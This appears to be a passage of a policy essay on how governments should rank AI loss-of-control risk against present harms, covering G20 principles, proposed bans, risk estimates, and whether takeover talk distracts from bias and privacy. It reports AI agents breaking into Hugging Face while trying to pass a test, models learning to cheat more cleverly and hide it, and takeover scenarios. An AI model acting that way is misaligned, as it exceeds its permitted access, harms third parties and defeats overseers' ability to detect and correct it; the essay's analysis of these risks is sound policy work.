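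These governments may still consider loss of control possible. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda agreed to the Seoul text on systems that evade oversight, and India's guidelines recommend human approval before an AI system takes critical actions. But a health minister in a country without a frontier developer can do little about how a company in California trains its agents. Putting access first is reasonable because the minister can help clinics get reliable software and people who know how to use it.

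Concerns about sovereignty and control also overlap. A ministry that runs its services on a foreign model depends on decisions it cannot review and a supplier it cannot easily replace. This resembles the passive route to loss of control, except that power passes to a foreign company as well as to a machine.

### Doubt, refusal and competing needs

The clearest recent statement of what governments will accept together came from G20 ministers in North Carolina. They endorsed the Carolina Principles, American guidelines that encourage governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, and consider the harm of delaying useful products. Eastland reports that support was unanimous and included China and Russia. Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* reports that the United States had said it would not invite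 South African officials to G20 meetings during its presidency, so South Africa was presumably absent. G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

Governments can support such a text for different reasons. One may doubt that AI systems will ever escape control. Another may accept the danger but think that regulation would do more harm or that other problems are more pressing.

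Eastern Eye reports that Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risks as a "hoax". But his administration has stopped two models, asked companies to monitor alignment and agreed to an incident channel with China, which suggests that its officials do see some danger. They seem to be worried mainly about hackers, weapons and foreign rivals, and strongly opposed to rules that other countries help to write. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already made that opposition clear at the Security Council.

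Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters at the North Carolina meeting that governments should "regulate practical and actual harm" and leave theoretical harm alone. Governments that followed this advice strictly could never justify a rule to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, because that harm stays theoretical until it happens. Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who also took part in the meeting, asked for international standards and oversight.

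The UK has held more than one of these positions. Its governments acknowledged the risk from 2023 but chose not to legislate, first because Rishi Sunak thought it was too early and later because growth and other business took priority. Burnham has given the subject much higher priority but has not yet changed the law. Less than three months before calling for guardrails, he signed the G20's Carolina Principles, which oppose new regulators. The two are partly compatible, because the principles encourage governments to vet new technologies together with companies, as AISI already does. A compact built on shared tests and incident reports could fit within the principles, but one that gave an international body the power to stop a model could not.

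How to raise the priority of loss of control depends on why it is low. Another serious incident might persuade a government that doubts the danger, but it would not remove the American objection to global governance or give Kenya the money or specialists for a testing institute. Burnham has offered to share AISI's expertise with other countries, which could help Kenya at fairly low cost.

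## What are the arguments for and against giving it priority?

A government that ranks loss of control below growth or cyber defence may be making a serious mistake, or it may be spending its money well. People who think it is a mistake usually argue along these lines:

1. Loss of control could be total and irreversible.
2. Preparing for it takes years.
3. Companies invest too little in preventing it.
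4. Clear warning may come too late.

They conclude that governments should give it priority now, without waiting for proof that it will happen.

An AI takeover could be a total loss for humanity without causing extinction. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems run the world as humans do now. He says anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people, and would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

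*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, argues that governments can't wait until such AI exists to prepare, because the necessary public institutions will take years to build. Three years after its launch, for example, AISI still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

Kolt (2024) gives two reasons to expect companies to underinvest in safety: they are under heavy pressure to outpace their competitors, and they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. A company that delays a model by six months for extra safety work loses sales, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Courts can partly correct this by making companies pay for damage, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

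The claim about warning is the most disputed, because the break-ins of 2026 were a warning and nobody died. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, summarises Christiano as saying that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. It differed mainly in that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Those are large differences, since OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test. But Christiano also thinks that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A year with fewer incidents could therefore mean that models have become safer or better at hiding what they do.

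The argument also depends on the assumptions that the risk is more than negligible and that governments know how to reduce it. Most objections are to one of these assumptions.

### From slowing down to a ban

Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as possible, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He would probably slow development now, until governments and companies have the security and rules to stop it later if necessary. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

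Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist at AISI, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says governments should already have slowed the AI race and should do so now. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could be enough to slow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects very fast progress, has described a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway self-improvement. In his scenario, discussed in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of work on alignment. Even with that delay, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

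Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. He argued in the magazine Persuasion in 2026 that no technical method in sight would keep people in control of systems vastly more capable than themselves. He thinks governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. Countries in the agreement could respond to a violation with sanctions, export controls or shared intelligence.

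The idea has supporters well beyond AI research. Miotti notes that Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, backed a call for a ban in autumn 2025. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits, up to and including a ban.

Enforcement would be harder than Miotti suggests. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what its owner is training there, and inspectors would need a definition of superintelligence that they could apply before anyone had built it. Miotti expects that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He treats this as a reason to hurry, but it also means a ban might stop working just as smaller groups became able to break it.

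The following month, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply in Persuasion, objected that holding back AI could deprive humanity of its best tools against other disasters. The same systems that could design a deadly virus could design a vaccine against it. This objection is strong against stopping AI in general but weaker against Miotti's narrower ban, which would leave existing models in use, unless designing the vaccine takes a system powerful enough to be banned.

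### An invented budget

None of these proposals shows how much a government should spend. Suppose, using invented figures, that a minister could spend the same budget either on averting £300 million of known harm, such as fraud and wrongful benefit decisions, or on reducing the chance of a £10 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%.

If the original chance is *p*, the expected benefit of the second option is *p* × 0.01 × £10 trillion, or *p* × £100 billion. That exceeds £300 million when *p* is above 0.3%. If the same money reduces the chance by only a thousandth of its value, the benefit falls to *p* × £10 billion and the threshold rises to 3%.

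Published estimates fall on both sides of these thresholds. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites another study in which a sceptical group and a concerned group gave estimates that differed by a factor of 250. The table shows what each estimate would imply for the minister.

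| Group | Estimate | Benefit if the chance falls by a hundredth | Benefit if it falls by a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | £100 million | £10 million |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | £380 million | £38 million |
| AI experts, median | 3% | £3 billion | £300 million |
| Concerned group | 25% | £25 billion | £2.5 billion |

With the larger reduction, only the sceptics would choose to prevent the known harm. With the smaller one, the superforecasters would join them, the AI experts would be indifferent, and only the concerned group would prefer to work on preventing the catastrophe. So the minister would have to know whose estimate was right and how much her money would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured either. The estimates are also a rough fit for this comparison, because they cover extinction from AI by any route, including misuse, while a £10 trillion disaster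 would fall far short of extinction.

At either threshold, the money lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3 in 100,000. The minister would almost certainly never see any result from it, but she would see the £300 million of averted harm within her term.

Adding up the harms in pounds also leaves out who bears them. Fraud and wrongful decisions fall on particular people, often poor ones, who have a claim on their own government. A global catastrophe would fall on everyone, including people in other countries and later generations, so a country that paid to prevent one would be paying mostly for other people's benefit. This method also treats a pound of loss the same in both cases, though people can recover from a lost welfare payment and might not recover from a permanent loss of control over AI.

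### Are the estimates good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not do this kind of calculation for AI. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a risk can be soundly estimated only by counting similar past events, as insurers do, or by calculating from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid strikes. They think neither method works for AI catastrophe, so they regard the published numbers as guesses.

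A forecaster can have a good record and still badly exaggerate very unlikely risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

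Critics of giving rogue AI priority also object on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection is strongest against bans and licences. It is much weaker against funding research or testing, which restricts nobody.

Christiano accepts part of their criticism. He says no model or comparable set of events could produce a figure for the risk, and calls any number a subjective opinion. He still thinks the risk is high because of what he has seen AI systems do. Governments still have to choose what to do without the numbers, and one that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were small or beyond its power to reduce.

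Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking experts about their evidence as well as their odds. He imagines a die with one face showing a star, two blank faces and three unseen faces. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, because one face certainly has a star. The "plausibility" is 4/6, because the three unseen faces could also have stars. Someone who judges by the visible faces alone would put the probability at 1/3.

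Two experts can both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% while differing greatly in how much they know. One might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. The other might have only 0.1% certainty that it will and 0.3% that it won't, with the remaining 99.6% reflecting ignorance. The second expert would still answer "25%", because 0.1 is a quarter of the 0.4 total. That expert's answer supports paying for research much more strongly than it supports imposing expensive restrictions.

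*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes another method, in which one group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate their probabilities and costs. This would at least force people to specify what they fear.

The events of 2026 have not narrowed the range of risk estimates. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%, but no estimate is widely accepted. The break-ins did little to narrow the range because they were a poor test of whether agents would resist a determined effort to stop them.

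### Managing AI like other technologies

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, as an alternative to restriction. The paper treats AI as a powerful tool, like electricity, that will take decades to change society. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, which they say nobody expects research to prove impossible.

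Their main reason for doubt is that organisations test a system on small jobs before they trust it with important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could run anything that mattered.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the fastest adopters will set the pace, not cautious institutions. The group expects AI companies to be among the most important of these adopters. If a company uses AI to build better AI, the dangerous stage could come before hospitals or banks have begun their trials.

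The Hugging Face attack supports that reply in one respect. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but OpenAI did not shut them down at the first signs. In September 2026 the two researchers wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

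They also think much of their view has held up. The agents' behaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small damage. This is reasonable evidence that warnings can come in time. However, OpenAI needed more than a week to find out that its own agents were responsible, which is less reassuring.

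Narayanan and Kapoor now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and governments to support better ways of controlling those agents. They expect extra money to achieve more in control than in alignment research, because OpenAI did not use known control methods that would have prevented the attack.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, opposes what it calls "extraordinary" intervention. It argues that such measures tend to restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies for what others do with their products, and bypass normal lawmaking. It prefers measures such as funding security work in schools, hospitals and power grids. The essay is mainly about misuse, and its objection to burdening companies for other people's acts is much weaker for loss of control. OpenAI was itself running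 the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule about how it runs them would restrict the party responsible.

The same essay acknowledges that resilience is also hard to put into practice, because it requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of organisations to act together, and the US government has a poor record at this. Restricting a few companies is easier, so governments may choose that even if resilience would work better.

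Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives a different reason for calm: every prominent incident has involved models in training or testing. It compares these to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to learn how it fails. The comparison is less reassuring because OpenAI's test caused damage at Hugging Face, which had no part in it.

### Can current methods produce superintelligence?

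Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, much of the urgency in Christiano's and Miotti's arguments disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent because intelligence has no single scale on which a machine could be far above a human.

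The AI Futures Project replies that size, like intelligence, has no single scale. A snake can be longer than a person but lighter, yet a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than both. The group also rejects the idea that AI will always need far more practice than people do. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so fast learning is possible, and the group sees no reason machines could not learn as fast or faster.

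Current results can't settle this question, but developments in 2026 made it less relevant to policy. Narayanan and Kapoor say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking, because its abilities are so uneven. A system can be poor at many ordinary tasks and still break into a company's servers. LeCun's argument also applies only to language models. If they stalled, governments would have more time, but they would still face the risks of any other method that worked.

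### Entrenching large firms and losing the race

Strict rules could help the companies that ask for them. If only a few approved firms are allowed to build advanced models, those firms face less competition. A flaw in one widely used model can also affect everyone who relies on it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* adds that firms promising extraordinary powers can make themselves indispensable advisers on their own regulation.

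This is a good reason to be suspicious of industry proposals, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. Lawmakers can also put the burden on the biggest developers, as California's law partly does. Bans on open-weight models would be much harder to defend against this objection, because they would remove the main alternative to the large firms.

Others fear that caution will let a rival take the lead. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI is unlike earlier inventions and concludes that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. That is a serious objection to one country stopping alone, especially as Narayanan and Kapoor think rivals can match the leading models within months. It is weaker against a verified agreement that binds both sides. Miotti argues that no country gains from a technology that could overpower its own security forces.

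There was some movement towards such an agreement in 2026. Xi Jinping warned in July that AI must not evade human control, The Korea Times reports, and the rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed greater caution. But the planned talks between China and the United States do not bind either side, so the fear of losing the race remains well founded.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some policies make sense whether or not AI ever threatens to escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" measures, and their examples include early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They say people on both sides of the debate also support transparency and auditing, although in May 2026 the two had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government.

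The people most worried about catastrophe recommend some of the same measures. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd looked for points of agreement among people he respects in the field. He recommends independent testing, tracking computing power, faster research on alignment and control, and emergency plans that include an off-switch. An outside audit of how a company contains its AI agents could reveal weaknesses that either a criminal or an agent might exploit.

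These measures help either side only if their details are right. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that even Europe's reporting rules could miss events like the Hugging Face attack unless regulators interpret them with the law's purpose in mind.

The two sides agree only in part, and no audit can settle their remaining disagreement. Todd wants governments to prepare now for a strategic slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing open models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

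Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators with limited staff give loss of control attention in proportion to the evidence, without dismissing it or taking resources from better-supported risks. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, takes a similar position. It treats the extinction estimates as unreliable but supports keeping the precautions. It says regulators should ask whether outsiders can test a system, whether its operators can withdraw its access, and whether a person can stop it in practice.

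### Catastrophe from many smaller harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the assumption that a catastrophe must come from a single event. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe her work, she distinguishes "decisive" risk, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from "accumulative" risk, in which AI gradually causes serious weaknesses and wears down economic and political institutions. For example, a country might lose trustworthy news and then confidence in its elections, and later be unable to respond when a cyberattack cuts off its power.

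If catastrophe happens that way, the minister in the invented example faces a false choice, because money spent on fraud or wrongful decisions might also reduce the chance of the £10 trillion disaster. She would have to count both benefits. Loss of control by the passive route could build up in a similar way.

Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about gradual harm but doubt that it would threaten humanity's existence. They note that Kasirzadeh's argument relies largely on deliberate attackers, whereas they worry about companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. The accumulative view is hard to use for setting priorities, because almost any harm from AI could be part of a longer chain of harms. Officials would first need evidence of which harms make others worse.

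## Does the focus on rogue AI draw attention from present harms?

Many campaigners thought in 2023 that the British government was working on the wrong harms. Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Rishi Sunak an open letter calling it a closed-door event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies.

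Their own examples were harms that AI already causes, which critics often call present harms: an algorithm fires someone, a lender treats an applicant unfairly because of her postcode, or the police use discredited software to predict crime. The UK had left such subjects to national policy and existing international bodies, but Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said British public bodies were themselves making automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale.

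The letter asked for a different balance and an equal say for the people most affected, without claiming that AI could never escape control. It argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

The organisers had not excluded civil society completely. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that signed the letter, says in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* that "a very few selected representatives" took part. Matt Clifford had attributed the limit of 100 attendees to the small venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The venue's size explains why the list was short, but not how the organisers divided the places between companies and everyone else.

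Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about a young father imprisoned because facial recognition misidentified him. She wanted the definition of AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

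Harris also called the larger dangers profound and said they demanded global action. But her two examples, cyberattacks and biological weapons, were both forms of misuse. The speech widened the meaning of AI safety but left out one of the summit's two main subjects, AI systems escaping their developers' control.

### Four complaints in one

Critics had been arguing for months that the focus on rogue AI draws attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru described talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. She doubted the credibility of those who praised AI's potential and then began warning of its dangers. An editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Existential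 risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a similar article by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, who wanted people to focus on real harm rather than "end-of-humanity hype".

These critics make at least four claims, often together:

- Talk of rogue AI takes the public's attention from present harms.
- It takes money that governments and donors would otherwise spend on them.
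- It takes up legislators' time.
- It lets AI companies decide what governments discuss.

Any of these could be true without the others. Companies might dominate a summit while the public still worries about bias, or a government might spend heavily on testing frontier models without delaying any law on discrimination.

One common reply is that people can care about both present harms and rogue AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks critics why they should not care about short-term risks, long-term risks and how the two connect. This is a good question for individual readers, but ministers have limited time and staff, so a minister who cares about both may still not act on both.

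Swoboda and colleagues examine the complaint more carefully. For each supposed effect of talk about existential risk, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They conclude that the claims are largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some distraction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, and much of their evidence consists of a few examples. Their three questions are still useful, because critics often show only that two things happened at the same time.

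### What the public worries about

The claim about attention, that a frightening story about extinction makes a story about loan applications seem trivial, is the only one that researchers have tested experimentally. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, looked for this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

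One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the three experiments, the ratings covered whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

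Headlines about extinction increased concern about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

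In the May experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger June experiment did not reproduce the difference.

The paper found no consistent evidence of distraction, so its title overstates the result. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went much further and said the experiments had shown the distraction claim to be false.

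The experiments can't show that much, because participants rated each risk on its own scale and could express concern about extinction without giving up any concern about bias. They also read only five headlines, whereas a regular news reader may see such stories for years.

Most importantly, the participants were members of the public, not ministers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, makes this point. It accepts that the result counts against a simple version of the distraction claim, but says the result doesn't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

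Officials at Bletchley chose to focus on misuse and loss of control and said that bias and misinformation belonged elsewhere, which displaced those subjects within that one meeting. Swoboda and colleagues see nothing unusual in this. They compare it to a climate summit, which puts global warming ahead of air pollution without anyone concluding that governments have forgotten about air pollution. But the comparison works only if someone else is dealing with the neglected subject, and the open letter's signatories thought that nobody in the British government was doing so adequately.

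Rogue AI may not hold the public's attention very well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about existential risk have failed to produce sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate the risk to their own lives. The paper tested messages on 1,063 people and reports that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The writers work in or near advocacy, so they have an interest in what persuades people, but their finding counts against the view that fear of extinction has displaced other worries.

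### Who loses the money?

If a government has a fixed budget for AI, spending more on testing whether a model could escape leaves less for checking the software that assesses benefit claims. Similarly, an engineer who joins the AI Security Institute (AISI) is not available to a regulator that investigates discrimination.

Governments have not had a fixed budget for AI. The UK created AISI in 2023 and has since promised more money for testing and cyber defence. If ministers had not created AISI, its budget of roughly $80 million a year might have gone to hospitals, defence or lower borrowing. Critics would have to show that it would have gone to work on present harms instead.

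One way to check is to compare AISI's budget with what British regulators of present harms spend on cases and investigations that involve AI. The Information Commissioner's Office handles privacy, the Equality and Human Rights Commission handles discrimination, and the Competition and Markets Authority protects consumers. Their total budgets would be misleading because most of their work has nothing to do with AI. The comparison would also need to start before 2023 to show how spending changed. If the regulators' AI spending fell as AISI's budget rose, critics would have a reason to look for a connection. If both rose, the claim that rogue AI draws attention from present harms would be much weaker.

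The argument over priorities helped bring about some of the funding for work on present harms. In her London speech, Harris announced that ten philanthropies had answered her call with an initial $200 million for aims such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. That is more than AISI seems to spend in two years, though the philanthropies did not have to spend the money that quickly, and private donors can't substitute for a regulator that has legal powers. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis in which Grunewald found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding while concern about existential risk grew. The analysis does not cover later years.

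When ministers renamed AISI in 2025, they said publicly that it would not work on bias, which is some evidence for the critics. But the reasons they gave were crime and national security, so if anything displaced bias at AISI, it was probably misuse rather than rogue AI.

In another version of the claim, critics say that warnings of all-powerful AI attract private investors by making the technology seem more valuable. According to Swoboda and colleagues, funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. That is plausible, because investors could see the product for themselves, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect from the warnings.

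Some safety work, but not all, could help with both kinds of harm. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of developers removing bias and toxic content from a model's training data. This might do a lot for people whom the model would otherwise treat unfairly, but someone worried about existential risk might expect it to achieve nothing. A funder who could pay for only one project would have to choose between this and work on existential risk.

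### Counting laws and documents

Legislative time is scarcer than money, since a parliament can pass only so many bills in a session. But loss of control appears in fairly few government documents, at least in the United States, and one might expect to see it in many if it were taking legislative time from present harms.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including proposals and enacted measures. It records which of 24 risks each document covers and in how much detail. The table gives some of the counts. "In detail" means that a document describes specific measures against a risk, usually in at least a paragraph.

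| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
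| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 21 | 1 |

The risk closest to rogue AI, AI that pursues its own goals, appears in less than half as many documents as discrimination and about a fifth as many as privacy. The gap with discrimination is wider among documents that cover a risk in detail, with 10 covering AI that pursues its own goals and 37 covering discrimination.

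That ranking depends partly on how one classifies "dangerous capabilities". This category covers abilities such as deception and self-copying, whether the harm comes from malicious people, a misaligned system or a malfunction. Adding it to the 38 documents on misaligned goals would give between 123 and 161 documents, depending on how many mention both. Rogue AI would then rank ahead of discrimination but still behind privacy, though the total would include many documents about misuse rather than rogue AI.

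The critics have a stronger case on work and economic power. Few federal documents deal with anything like the open letter's complaints about unfair dismissals and the growing influence of a handful of companies, and only one covers the concentration of power in detail. But the risk at the top of the table is that somebody will attack an AI system or exploit a flaw in it. If federal officials have been distracted from workers, concern about ordinary cybersecurity is a more likely cause than fear of a machine takeover.

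These counts have several limitations. The archive mostly leaves out laws that aren't specific to AI, such as a ban on discrimination by all employers, so the counts probably understate protection against present harms. A minor proposal also counts as much as a major executive order. And the study adds up six years of documents, so it can't show whether attention to discrimination fell after Bletchley.

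Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, classified the documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* says the project chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* warns that the model tends to overstate how many risks a document covers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that the researchers also set aside an early finding on "governance failure" because the model had misinterpreted the category.

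Other counts give similar results. In the study by Schwab and colleagues, about twice as many risk-assessment provisions named fundamental rights as named loss of control. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post in which one person scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies, gives them an average of 0.64 out of 3 for how well they address 29 types of risk. Coverage of economic and societal risks was very poor. The best coverage of frontier risks came from companies' voluntary policies, which take up no legislative time.

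### Which bills passed and which stalled

California legislated on present harms before it legislated on loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill might burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation, and that it overlooked smaller models that could be just as disruptive. A year later he signed SB 53, which includes rules on loss of control.

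Joe Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, as well as models that could evade human control. Both subjects lost their place in federal policy when Donald Trump revoked the order. If they had been competing for that place, one might have gained from the other's loss.

Two developments in May 2026 count somewhat against the view that there is no trade-off. *Daily Briefing* (2026), a personal news digest and so a weak source, reports both. The US Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. These include systems for hiring and assessing loans, the kinds of decision the open letter was about.

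In Europe, rules on present harms were delayed while the Code of Practice, which has a section on loss of control, was already in use. The digest reports that the law firm Covington described the deal as relief on deadlines and "targeted simplification", which suggests that the pressure came from companies that had to follow the rules, even though the timing looks like displacement. The same deal also addressed present harms by adding bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

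Britain is also a poor example for the critics. Its ministers have talked about loss of control since 2023 without introducing a bill on frontier AI. The subject has no doubt taken up time in committees and ministers' offices, but it can't have pushed a bill on discrimination out of the parliamentary timetable, because there was no frontier AI bill to take its place.

In most of these cases, a desire for economic growth or opposition from companies explains the delay better than fear of rogue AI does. I infer this from only a few well-known laws. A government could have set aside a less prominent bill to work on frontier AI without anyone outside government noticing.

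### Do AI companies set the agenda?

The complaint about companies has better evidence than the other three. Critics think that when a company warns of a danger only a few experts understand, governments invite its leaders to explain it. In their account, the leaders then recommend rules for future models or promise to regulate themselves, and no one at the meeting discusses what the company's current products do.

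AI companies are invited to government discussions of rogue AI. They attended the Bletchley summit, while signatories of the open letter complained of having little say. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council when it discussed loss of control in September 2026. No one wrongly refused a loan or a benefit by an algorithm appears in accounts of that session.

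It is harder to show that talk of rogue AI gave AI companies their place in policy discussions. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives have long dominated such discussions in many industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco and energy companies did. AI companies are rich and know more than anyone else about their own models, so governments would probably have invited them even if the topic had been discrimination. Academics and civil society figures, many with no product to sell, also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

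Companies also disagree about what they want from governments. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, argued much like the critics that current problems with AI deserve full attention, and said he was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta later did not sign the EU's Code. Jensen Huang of Nvidia likewise does not want governments to act on theoretical harm. Concern for present harms can therefore also serve a company's interests, if it helps prevent rules on the next generation of models.

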